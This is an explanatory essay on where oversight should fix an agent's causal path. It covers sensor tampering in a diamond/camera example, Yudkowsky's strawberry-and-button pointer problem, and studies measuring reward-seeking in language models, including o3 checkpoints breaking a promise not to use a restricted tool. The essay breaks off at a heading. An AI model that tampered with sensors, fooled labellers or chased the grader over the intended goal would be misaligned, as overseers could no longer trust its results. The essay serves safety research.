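# Which parts of an action's causal path oversight should hold fixed

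## The problem and the causal tools it needs

People who supervise an AI agent usually judge its actions by their results, but they rarely see those results directly. They rely on a camera, a test log, a written report or a human rater's score, and the agent's actions can change these too. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to do whatever brings it the most reward, because reward counts the same whether it comes from altering the camera or from doing the job. Researchers in AI safety have therefore asked which links between an action and its evaluation an overseer should treat as fixed. They want an agent to get credit for bringing about the intended outcome (the state of the world the overseer wants) and none for changing how anyone observes or scores it. Much of this work rests on causal modelling, which began with the statistician Sewall Wright in the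 1920s and owes much of its modern form to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

### A robot, a diamond and a camera

In an invented case small enough to compute by hand, a robot looks after a diamond overnight. In the morning the owner sees only a camera reading, and the robot's reward is that reading minus a penalty for whatever the robot did.

The robot can idle, which carries no penalty and leaves the diamond a 0.5 chance of still being there in the morning. It can guard the diamond, which carries a penalty of 0.1 and raises the chance to 0.8. Or it can fake the camera's reading, say by taping a photograph of the diamond over the lens. Faking carries no penalty and leaves the chance at 0.5, but the camera now shows a diamond whether or not the real one is still there.

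Five variables describe this setup. A is the robot's action. D is 1 if the diamond is present and 0 if it is gone. C is the camera's setting, honest or faked. O is the reading, 1 for a diamond and 0 for none. R is the reward, which is O minus the penalty for A.

| Action | Chance that D = 1 | Camera (C) | Average reading | Cost | Expected reward | Intended value (D minus cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
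| Idle | 0.5 | honest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guard | 0.8 | honest | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fake | 0.5 | faked | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A robot that maximises expected reward will fake. The owner then gets 0.5 in intended value, no more than if the robot had done nothing all night, whereas guarding would have brought 0.7. As long as the camera is accurate, ranking idling and guarding by reward gives the same order as the owner's ranking. The scoring rule itself is therefore sound, and the problem arises through C.

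In the toy example, the owner could make guarding the best choice again by announcing a fine of more than 0.3 for faking. But to collect the fine, the owner needs a way other than the camera to detect the photograph, and in a real system the owner must also have anticipated the photograph.

### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, and no chain of arrows leads back to the variable where it began. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, which can prompt a call from the security company. Influence runs only in the direction of the arrows, so setting off the alarm by hand may prompt the call but will not cause a burglary.

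The diamond graph has six arrows. Three leave A, for D, C and R; one goes from D to O and one from C to O; the last goes from O to R. A causal path is a chain of such arrows along which a change in one variable can reach another, and three causal paths lead from the action to the reward:

- A → D → O → R, through the diamond
- A → C → O → R, through the camera's setting
- A → R, through the cost

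The owner is content for the reward to depend on the diamond and the cost. Faking earns reward because of another causal path, which runs through the camera's setting.

A graph records which variables depend on which and leaves out how. It therefore holds strictly less information than the equations behind it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out. A camera that showed an empty pedestal whenever the diamond was there would have the same arrows as a good one. To get the "how", one needs a structural causal model. In the form that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, take over from Pearl, such a model has one function per variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms are independent of each other, and they carry all the randomness. For the diamond, the only noise that matters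 is what kind of night it is. One way to write the equations is:

- Night: no thief (probability 0.5), a timid thief (0.3) or a determined thief (0.2)
- D = 1 if there is no thief, or if the thief is timid and A = guard; otherwise D = 0
- C = faked if A = fake; otherwise C = honest
- O = D if C = honest; O = 1 if C = faked
- R = O − 0.1 if A = guard; otherwise R = O

The action and the kind of night together determine every other value. The line for O is the sensor relation, the rule by which the task-relevant state of the world produces an observation. C is the part of that rule that the robot can affect.

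An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations alone. Suppose the owner takes the diamond away at dusk, which is do(D = 0). A robot that guards now ends the night with a reading of 0 and a reward of −0.1, while a robot that fakes still gets a reward of 1. Nothing upstream of D changes, so the chances of the three kinds of night stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Observing that D is 0, unlike setting it to 0, gives information about D's causes. An owner who finds the diamond missing after the robot has idled learns that a thief came, timid with probability 0.6 and determined with probability 0.4.

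A potential response is the value a variable would take under an intervention. D_guard is the diamond's state if the robot were to guard, and D_idle is its state if the robot were to idle. On a night with a timid thief, D_idle is 0 and D_guard is 1; with a determined thief, both are 0. Averaged over nights, the potential responses give the 0.5 and 0.8 in the table, but they also show on which nights guarding makes the difference, which the table alone cannot. For example, a patrolling robot might scare off timid thieves but occasionally draw one to a house that would otherwise have had a quiet night. With the right frequencies, the averages would be the same. The share of nights on which the diamond survives under both actions could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, and no experiment would reveal it, since the robot either guards or idles on any one night.

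Some statisticians distrust potential responses for this reason. *Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks* (2025) compares the potential-outcome, graphical and structural approaches, and notes that a fourth, decision-theoretic approach avoids such unobservable quantities. Researchers who study agent incentives have mostly accepted potential responses, because they need to ask what would have happened if an action had affected one thing but not another.

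Answering that question requires a nested potential response, in which one intervention sets a variable to the value it would have under another. For example, we can let the robot fake while setting the camera to the state it would have been in if the robot had idled. The camera then shows the real scene, the diamond has its usual 0.5 chance, and the expected reward is 0.5, compared with 1.0 when faking also affects the camera. No robot could both tape up the photograph and leave the lens clear, but the model still assigns this combination a definite value. Everitt and colleagues give an example from content recommendation, asking how often a user would click on an ordinary post if the user held the opinions that some other post would have produced. Path-specific effects also use nested potential responses. They are the effects of a change when only chosen causal paths transmit it and the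 others carry baseline values, meaning the values they would have under some default action.

### Where the agent comes in

Nothing so far marks the robot as an agent, and A could equally be a coin toss. A causal influence diagram marks the agent by sorting the nodes of a causal graph into three kinds. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises, and all other nodes are chance nodes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) draws these as squares, diamonds and circles, respectively. Unlike the other arrows, those into a decision node show what information the agent has when it chooses. The robot in the example chooses without any information, so no arrows point into A.

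In the diamond diagram, A is the decision, R is the utility, and D, C and O are chance nodes. The owner's real interest, D minus cost, is not in the diagram. Adding it would not change what the robot does, because it would have no arrow to R.

Adding equations to the diagram turns it into a structural causal influence model. Every variable has a function except the decision, which gets one only when the agent picks a policy, a rule for choosing actions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces these models to Koller and Milch's diagrams for games with several players, which later work tied more closely to Pearl's equations.

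The concept that later designs for tamper-resistant agents lean on most is the instrumental control incentive: an agent's reason to influence a variable because doing so raises its utility. Everitt and colleagues, in *Agent Incentives*, define it with a nested potential response. Let U be the agent's total utility and X_d the value that X would take under decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes,

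E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U],

where d can be any decision open to the agent. A less formal version comes from Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. Give the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts in every other way. If the copy that works through X makes a difference to utility, the incentive exists.

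In the diamond example, the best policy is to fake the camera reading, which earns a reward of 1.0. If the robot fakes but the camera (C) is set as idling would leave it, the reward falls to 0.5, so there is an instrumental control incentive on C. If the robot fakes but the diamond (D) gets the better chance it would have had under guarding, the photograph still covers the lens and the reading is still 1. The reward stays at 1.0, so there is no incentive on D.

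That result depends on the option to fake. Without it, guarding is the best policy, with a reward of 0.7. Giving the diamond the chances it has on an idle night would then lower the reward to 0.4, so the incentive on D returns. The option to fake therefore creates a reason to control the camera and removes the reason to protect the diamond.

An incentive on a variable does not guarantee that the agent will exploit it. Suppose faking the camera reduced the robot's reward by 0.4. Faking would then earn 0.6, so the robot would guard instead and earn 0.7. But it would earn 0.9 if it could guard and also have a faked camera without the reduction, so the incentive on C remains even though the robot never touches the camera. A trick that reduced the reward by less could make faking worthwhile again.

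The concept also doesn't cover everything an action changes. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) describe a man, Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car as well. Bob would have had no reason to light the fire if the money had been coming anyway, but he would still have lit it if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway. The payout is therefore a means or an end for him, and the car's destruction is a side effect. Ward and colleagues base their definition of intention on this contrast and prove that its graphical test is identical to the one for instrumental control incentives. By that definition, the robot intends the reading of 1, because idling would serve it equally well if an idle night were certain to produce the same reading.

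### What the diagram can and cannot establish

A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, one whose arrows all point forward, runs from the decision to a utility node and either passes through X or ends at it. A robot that could not fake would gain from choosing the kind of night, since idling through a night with no thief earns 1.0 and guarding on an ordinary night averages 0.7. But no arrow leads from the decision A to the night, so the diagram admits no such incentive on it.

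A diagram that admits an incentive shows only that the incentive is possible. Suppose the owner puts the camera behind thick glass, so that no action of the robot's can reach its setting. The arrow from A to C disappears, and with it every path from A to R through C. The action then cannot affect reward through C, whatever the equations and probabilities are, so the incentive is ruled out. The presence of a path proves much less, because an arrow from X to Y means only that Y may depend on X, and the actual equation for Y may not use X. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues, in the reward-tampering paper, use diagrams only to assert that an instrumental goal is absent. In the diamond's case, the graph contains the path A → D → O → R, but the calculation found no incentive on D because O does not depend on D under the best policy.

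A cleverer test could not remove this asymmetry. Everitt, Carey and their co-authors proved that for any diagram with a path of the right kind, some set of equations produces the incentive, so anyone who has only the diagram must allow for that possibility.

The asymmetry is useful to a designer who wants to certify that an agent has no reason to touch its camera, because the test may raise false alarms but will not miss an incentive if the graph is right. If the robot can persuade the cleaner to move the camera and the graph omits that arrow, the certificate is worthless. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationships must be known, but say that they often follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. This is a fair answer for reward code that the designers wrote themselves, but it is less reassuring for cameras and human raters, which are part of the outside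 world. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis descriptive because it derives incentives from a given causal graph.

The test has two further practical limits. It shows whether an incentive exists but not how strong it is, so a camera that yields an extra 0.001 of reward gets the same result as one that yields 0.5. It also assumes a single decision. For an agent that acts many times, one can treat the whole policy as one decision, or fix the policies for all decisions except one. Neither approach is always safe when several parts of a system adapt to each other. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of actor-critic training, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, which depends directly on the action, so no path runs through the state of the world and the test finds no incentive to control that state. But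 the critic keeps adjusting its scores to predict the real reward, so the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the state.

### Four things "hold fixed" can mean

An overseer who wants to hold part of the causal path fixed could be asking for any of four things.

The overseer may want to keep a variable from changing in the world. For the diamond, that means putting the camera behind glass so that C stays accurate whatever the robot does. For a reward signal, Everitt and colleagues mention isolating or encrypting the process that computes it.

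The overseer may instead leave the variable free to change and score the action as if the variable had its baseline value. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop this approach for training in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They distinguish an agent that does not intend to affect a variable from one that tries to keep the variable constant or to avoid influencing it.

A different requirement is that the sensor relation stay the same, so that the reading changes only when the diamond comes or goes. Everitt and colleagues allow this relation some ordinary variation, as when a robot turns its head and its camera turns too. They call a change beyond the intended range sensor tampering, as distinct from reward function tampering, which targets the scoring rule.

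Or the overseer may require the result to arise by the same mechanism as in trusted cases. The mechanism here is the process that produced the result on that occasion. If a photograph is taped over the lens and the diamond survives the night, the reading of 1 is true but fails this requirement, because the photograph produced it.

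## Which link in the causal chain a goal refers to

All four approaches assume that someone has already specified where in the causal chain the intended outcome lies. In the diamond example that was easy, because the graph had a node for the diamond. An AI system that learns its goal from labelled examples has only the labels, which a chain of causes produced, and no node in that chain is marked as the intended outcome.

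### The strawberry and the button

In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an AI whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. A person could do this by buying one at the supermarket. To teach the AI what a strawberry is, User1 places strawberries and other objects in front of the webcam. User2 watches and presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal, which labels that case as a positive example. After training, the AI will supply the objects itself.

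Each label comes from a causal chain: a strawberry grows on a farm, User1 carries it to the pedestal, and User2 sees it there, classifies it and presses the button. The designers mean the strawberry on the pedestal, but they can only indicate it through User2's judgement and her button press. Several other concepts also sort the training cases well, including "objects that come from strawberry farms", "objects that make User2 think of a strawberry" and "anything that ends with the button being pressed".

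These concepts no longer apply to all the same cases once the AI can make things itself. It might build a plastic strawberry good enough to fool User2, or a small robot that presses the button.

| Event | A strawberry on the pedestal? | Does User2 think so? | Button pressed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User1 brings a real strawberry | yes | yes | yes |
| The AI makes a convincing plastic one | no | yes | yes |
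| User2 slips while looking at a scarf | no | no | yes |
| A small robot presses the button | no | no | yes |

Only the last column matches the label in every row. Adding a User3 with a button to override fakes lengthens the chain but doesn't change its structure, because the AI could also fool or bypass User3.

Even an AI with no human labeller would face a simpler version of the problem, because it observes only a pattern of pixels and not the strawberry itself. Yudkowsky's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016) notes that an AI whose goal is the pixel pattern could satisfy it by holding a picture up to the webcam. The designers want the goal to refer to the strawberry, a nearby cause of the pixels. In the diamond example, this is the difference between a goal about D and a goal about O.

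### Why the button fits the labels best

Yudkowsky argues that the wrong concept will win because it predicts the labels better. The argument has five steps:

1. The labels record button presses, and each press has a chain of causes behind it.
2. A concept about a late link already takes the earlier links into account. If strawberry-shaped things make User2 press the button, then they are among the events that end in a press.
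3. A concept about an early link cannot do the same for the later ones. Nothing about a strawberry reveals what happened in the control room.
4. Labellers make mistakes, and the causes of those mistakes lie downstream of the object on the pedestal.
5. A learner that seeks only predictive accuracy, and understands the whole chain, will therefore settle on "whatever gets the button pressed".

The mislabelled scarf illustrates the fourth step. User2 slips on a banana peel and her finger hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. A learner that interprets the labels as being about strawberries has to treat this one as noise. Modelling User2's beliefs doesn't help, because she never believed the scarf was a strawberry. But a learner that models the button can explain the press, and will predict more positive labels whenever there is a banana peel on the control room floor. Similarly, if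 a few deceptive fakes get into the training set, the learner can predict the labels best by modelling what makes a person believe that something is a strawberry.

For a simple chain, the second and third steps follow from the data processing inequality in information theory. Let S be whether there is a strawberry, B what User2 believes and L the label, and suppose S affects L only through B. Then I(S; L) ≤ I(B; L), so whether there is a strawberry cannot carry more information about the label than User2's belief does. The two quantities are equal if User2 never errs during training. In that case, all three concepts fit the labels perfectly, and accuracy gives the learner no reason to prefer any of them.

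The fifth step depends on the learner being optimised only for accuracy. Most learning methods also favour simpler explanations, explicitly or otherwise, and a strawberry is simpler than a person looking at one. As a rough calculation, suppose User2 labels 10,000 objects and gets 1 in 100 wrong. A learner that predicts labels from strawberries alone needs about 808 extra bits to record where the errors fell. A model of User2 that predicted every error would make the total description shorter if adding the model took fewer than 808 bits. With 100 labels and the same error rate, the limit would be about 8 bits. A preference for simplicity therefore gives the strawberry concept less protection as labels accumulate.

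The number of bits needed to model User2 also depends on what the learner already knows. Building a model of human psychology from nothing would take far more than 808 bits, but an AI that already had one for other purposes would only need to refer to it. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that the problem may appear late. An AI that understands strawberries but not people might learn the right concept during development, then find one that fits better once it understands User2.

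### Why experiments make it worse

A careful learner with two rival hypotheses would normally test a case where their predictions differ. Here, that means pressing the button when User2 does not think there is a strawberry. The press produces a positive label, which supports the button hypothesis. Similarly, showing User2 a plastic strawberry supports "what User2 takes for a strawberry" over "strawberry".

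The AI gets the result of every such experiment through the channel whose meaning is in question. It is trying to learn what the label was supposed to stand for, but the experiment can only show what causes the label. The result is correct about causes, but the AI is mistaken if it treats that result as an answer about the goal.

The same problem limits how much the usual remedy, gathering more data, can help. Extra examples help to distinguish strawberries from raspberries, which User2 can tell apart, but not from fakes that she cannot detect. Each fake she labels positive is evidence for the wrong concept.

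### Yudkowsky's remedies

Yudkowsky discusses three kinds of remedy. The first is conservatism, under which the AI would plan events as similar as possible to those that people labeled positive. If User1's strawberries always came from one supermarket, the AI would go to the same supermarket and buy the same brand. Nobody needs to say which link matters, because the AI tries to reproduce all of them. It would avoid a plan in which a robot runs at the button, because that looks nothing like the training cases. But the AI is confined to what people have already shown it, and somebody still has to choose how to measure similarity.

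The AI could also ask, either by describing the rival concepts in words or by presenting a hypothetical case in enough detail and from enough angles for a person to see that the strawberry is plastic. Yudkowsky insists that it should not ask by trying real examples, for the reason just given. Asking in words avoids that, but it requires the AI to report what it knows even when the webcam would not show it. Getting the AI to do this is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

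The most direct remedy would have the algorithm look for a simple relation between the strawberry and the label, and reject any relation that passes through its model of User2 or through force on the button. Its designers would need a way to mark those parts of the model as too complicated or too far downstream. Yudkowsky thinks existing machine-learning methods might be a starting point for this.

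He objects that the forbidden model can return elsewhere. The algorithm can't use its User2 node, but it could add increasingly complicated properties to the object on the pedestal, such as a certain amount of gloss, a particular arrangement of seeds, or a specific shade of red under a given light. With enough detail, these properties would describe whatever User2 would accept. The concept would then seem to be about the strawberry while containing an implicit model of her. A plastic strawberry would satisfy the concept, and any experiment would confirm it.

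Yudkowsky thinks this problem might be solvable. An algorithm might recognise when a property of the object belongs further down the chain, or a penalty in training might push all inference about User2 into the User2 node. Designers could also freeze the concept's complexity once the AI had learned it well enough, or use a causal model coarse enough that the people monitoring the training would notice anything so intricate in the strawberry node.

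Freezing the complexity looks the easiest of these to try. The calculation above suggests it might work, because a learner that cannot use more bits for the object cannot describe User2 there. But a real strawberry concept also needs some complexity to cover white varieties, squashed fruit and perhaps a strawberry grown in a laboratory. Nobody knows in advance how much complexity these cases need and how much would let the learner describe User2.

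He also proposes a toy test. The experimenter builds a small world with a stand-in for User2 that makes regular mistakes, and gives the AI a way to press the labelling button. The test phase then adds new regularities in the labeller's behaviour or new ways to manipulate the button, to imitate an AI gaining abilities. The algorithm passes if it keeps pursuing the compact properties of the strawberry. For the simpler problem, with only sense data, he asks for an algorithm that has a causal model, can learn concepts at any level of that model and can pursue a learned goal. It must also be able to spoof its own senses but still pursue the thing in the world, because an AI that couldn't spoof them would look well-behaved whichever concept it had learned.

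### The frog, the fly and the distality problem

Philosophers of mind faced much the same question before AI researchers did. When a fly passes a frog, light from the fly forms an image on the frog's retina, the retina sends signals to the brain, and a certain pattern of brain activity makes the frog snap its tongue. Most people would say that the brain activity represents the fly, even though the retinal image is a more reliable cause of it, since any dark pellet that makes the same image will trigger the same snap. The distality problem is to explain why a representation is about a distant cause, such as the fly, when closer causes correlate with it better.

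Which link a goal refers to is often confused with how the goal describes that link. Even if the frog's state is about the object in front of it, the content could be "fly", "frog food" or "small dark moving thing", all of which describe the same link. The strawberry case raises both questions, since the goal could refer to the strawberry or to the button, which are at different distances along the causal chain, and it could describe the strawberry as a "strawberry" or as a "thing shaped like a strawberry".

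Fred Dretske's answer in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from perceptual constancy. As someone walks around a chair, the retinal image keeps changing while the perception of a chair stays the same. The perception therefore carries information about the chair but not about any one image. Under Dretske's strict definition, a signal carries the information that something is F only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is F is 1.

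The constancy argument rules out the pixels, because a strawberry seen from the left and from the right gives two different images but the same label. It does not rule out User2's belief, which also stays the same as the view changes and is closer to the label. The scarf is a further problem, because after one press without a strawberry, a press no longer guarantees a strawberry. Dretske handled mistakes by saying that a learning period fixes the content and that errors are possible only afterwards. Jerry Fodor objected that anything that would have produced the signal during learning also counts, even if it never turned up. User2 would have pressed the button for a good plastic strawberry on the first day of training if User1 had brought one. So on Dretske's account, the AI's concept would refer to something beyond the webcam image, but that could easily be User2's belief.

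In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and later work, Ruth Millikan ties a representation's content to the conditions that the system using it has historically needed to do its job. The frog's brain state guides its tongue and ultimately helps feed it. Ancestral frogs that snapped at a fly-like image with no fly behind it got no meal, so on her account the content is something like "frog food here" rather than the image on the retina.

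Whether it would pick out the strawberry depends on what counts as the consumer. If someone had always eaten the strawberries, and training had rewarded the AI only when they were edible, the history would support reading the goal as referring to real strawberries. But in Yudkowsky's set-up, a button press strengthened the AI's successful behaviour, and a plastic strawberry would have worked just as well, so the history supports reading the goal as referring to the button. User2 could improve the set-up by biting into the object before pressing the button, which would rule out plastic fruit but not a robot that reaches the button first.

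In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander argues that what a perceptual system represents depends on what it was selected to respond to. A frog's visual system responds to retinal images as a means of responding to objects, not the reverse, so it represents the objects. Neander prefers to describe the content as something closer to "small dark moving thing" than to "fly" or "food", because size, darkness and motion are the features that the frog's brain can distinguish.

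Neander's account has a clear advantage when applied to the AI, because it rules out the button press as what the concept refers to. The press has not happened yet when the trained system classifies a new object, so the system cannot be responding to it. But the object may have the property of looking like a strawberry to User2, as a plastic strawberry does, and a system trained on her labels was selected for responding to exactly that property. Neander's account therefore stops the concept from referring to later links in the chain but still allows the re-entry that worried Yudkowsky.

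So under all three accounts, User2's labels alone would not make the goal refer to the strawberry. The accounts also serve a different purpose from an overseer's. Philosophers usually start with a frog whose evolutionary history is finished and ask what its states are about. An AI's designer can still change the AI's history, which on Millikan's and Neander's accounts would change the content of its states.

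### When the strawberry is only in a person's model

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI's model of the world contains a strawberry, so the designers need only point to it. John Wentworth questions that assumption in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), arguing that what people value depends on latent variables in their own models, meaning things they infer and do not observe directly. In symbols, a person chooses actions to maximise E[u(X)], where the variables X and the expectation both come from that person's model.

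This helps explain why fooling User2 doesn't count as success. She wants there to be a strawberry, and her belief is only her estimate of whether there is one. People also care about things they will never check, such as the happiness of strangers. A goal written in terms of what people observe or come to believe leaves those things out.

It also creates a new difficulty, because an AI might predict the webcam perfectly with a model made of particles and forces, in which no variable corresponds to a strawberry. Someone then has to specify which function of the AI's variables matches the strawberry variable in User2's head. Several functions may agree on ordinary fruit but differ on a strawberry assembled atom by atom. There may also be no match, as when a person wants the household ghost to be content but no ghost exists. Researchers in the incentive literature solve Wentworth's problem by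 hand when they draw and name the node in a causal diagram.

Abram Demski's posts on stable pointers to value separate an easy form of the problem from a hard one. In *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017), he considers an agent that predicts its future reward signal and tries to make it high. Such an agent gains by seizing control of whatever produces the signal. A known fix is to have the agent score predicted futures with its current utility function. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the function tomorrow, because today's decision doesn't depend on the rewritten function. Designs with belief-based rewards apply a related idea to sensors.

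The repair works if the designers can write the utility function down. In the hard form of the problem they can't, so they have to define it indirectly, as whatever some person values or would approve of. If the AI's current function is "what User2 will label positive", then changing User2 scores well even by the current function. The definition has to keep referring to her values while the AI learns about them from behaviour it can influence. A 2018 sequel covers environmental goals, which concern parts of the world that the agent must infer from its observations. Between them, Wentworth and Demski show that even an AI that knew strawberries and User2 very well would still need to be told how her words connect to its own model. Whether the strawberry also has to reach the pedestal by an acceptable route is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as the problem of deviant causal chains.

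### Which link training selects

Yudkowsky's argument concerns an idealised learner. Researchers can now test something similar on language models trained with reinforcement learning, where an automated grader scores the model's outputs in place of User2. The strawberry corresponds to what users and developers intend, and the button corresponds to what the grader rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking, by contrast, means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing boat that hacks its reward by spinning in circles but is not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of reward. A model that could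 rig its unit tests, but holds back because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without hacking. Its output is exactly what the designers wanted, so an overseer cannot tell from the output which link the model is tracking.

The study separates the two links by changing the model's beliefs. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, train two copies of the same model on invented documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy reads that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that some other authority prefers the opposite. The other copy reads the reverse. Both then do the same coding tasks, and the measure is

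grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f),

where rate_f is how often the code shows feature f, G is the grader and D is the other authority. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap near 0, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 1.

The method includes an opposing authority because simpler versions failed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes early trials in which models were told about one authority at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Stating the preferences in the prompt has a different weakness, because a capable model may recognise the test and respond to what it infers the tester wants.

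The researchers intervene on the model's beliefs and measure the effect on its behaviour, so the measurement does not use the grader's verdict. This avoids the problem in Yudkowsky's experiments, where the AI pressed the button and took the label as its answer.

They applied it to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. The coding features were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The team also ran a higher-stakes test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it.

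| Checkpoint | Promise broken when documents say the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences. The late model's 87% is close to its rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from documents saying that the grader rewards honesty. Both early figures are well below that checkpoint's starting rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much text about honesty made both copies more honest in general. This makes the individual percentages hard to interpret but affects the difference between them less.

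To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had been trained to please. A version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less after similar training, which matched Redwood's impression of how thoroughly it had adopted reward hacking.

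This is good evidence that the late checkpoints' beliefs about the grader affected what they did, but weaker evidence about which link in the causal chain their goals refer to. The researchers' definition covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. In Yudkowsky's terms, the chain continues beyond the button, and a model might be aiming at a later link.

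The result may also not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The effect did not replicate. This fits poorly with Meinke's view that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, though the two training runs may have differed in scale and variety.

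Variety could matter a great deal, according to recent work on why training favours some traits over others. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If z is the level of a trait and w is relative success, with an average of 1, the change in the trait's average level is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The first term is selection, in which a trait spreads if the outputs that have it tend to earn more reward. The second covers changes in the trait as it is passed on. In a model learning to solve maths word problems, the researchers tracked internal features whose initial correlation with reward was positive, negative or negligible. This correlation was associated with the direction each feature moved, but was a poorer guide to how far it moved.

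On this account, training does not immediately favour the button over the strawberry while both earn the same reward, so something else must decide between them. *Physics of RL* examines what that could be, using a toy model that classes each attempt at a task as either reward-seeking or not. With a single task, reward-seeking can become dominant if it earns more from the start or if the model gets better at it faster. With many tasks, a skill learned on one may also carry over to others, so adding tasks favours reasoning about the grader if it transfers better than task-specific habits do. In the simulations, even a very rare tendency to seek reward came to dominate when there were enough different tasks.

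The toy model assumes that getting better at doing the task directly does not improve the reward-seeking approach, an assumption its author concedes is probably unrealistic. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well but is not reward-seeking, so broad usefulness cannot be what sets reward-seeking apart.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, generalises the idea. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

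For example, suppose User2 in the strawberry case also labels gloves, mugs and umbrellas. The AI now has four intended concepts to learn, each from a quarter of the examples, but the button is the same every time, so whatever it learns about getting the button pressed is useful in all four tasks.

Developers who want a model to learn the intended goal usually add varied training cases in which the goal and its imitations lead to different behaviour. That should still work against imitations the grader can recognise. But Højmark and colleagues point out that it does not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores well on every added case. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, the extra variety could even make reward-seeking more common.

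## When an outcome comes about by the wrong route

Even if the goal does refer to the strawberry on the pedestal, or to the diamond itself, an agent can produce that outcome in a way that earns it no credit. Suppose the robot trips over a chair while carrying the photograph to the camera, and the crash scares off a thief. The diamond is safe because of what the robot did, but nobody would say the robot guarded it. Philosophers call such routes deviant causal chains and have studied them mostly in theories of action and perception.

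### The climber and the wild pigs

Deviant chains are a problem for the causal theory of action, which Donald Davidson set out in the 1960s. On this theory, an action is intentional if the agent's reason for it, a desire plus a belief about how to satisfy it, also caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates why Davidson included causation. Larry goes to a barber who also sells cream soda. He wants a haircut and wouldn't mind a soda, so either desire would make sense of the trip. Davidson thinks that if Larry went for the haircut, it can only be because his desire for one caused him to go.

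Davidson himself showed in 1973 that causation is not enough to make an action intentional. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused him to do it, but he did not do it intentionally. In another of his examples, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

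Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, separates the two cases by the stage at which the chain goes wrong. The climber's chain goes wrong between his mental state and his movement (basic deviance), so he performs no action at all. The gunman does act, because he fires at his victim on purpose, and his chain goes wrong afterwards (non-basic deviance). Non-basic deviance can also happen inside the agent's body. Keil cites Ralf Stoecker's example of a man who injects himself with a useless anti-nausea drug so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit and he feels better. This counts as non-basic because the man has already acted when the chain goes wrong.

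### Three repairs

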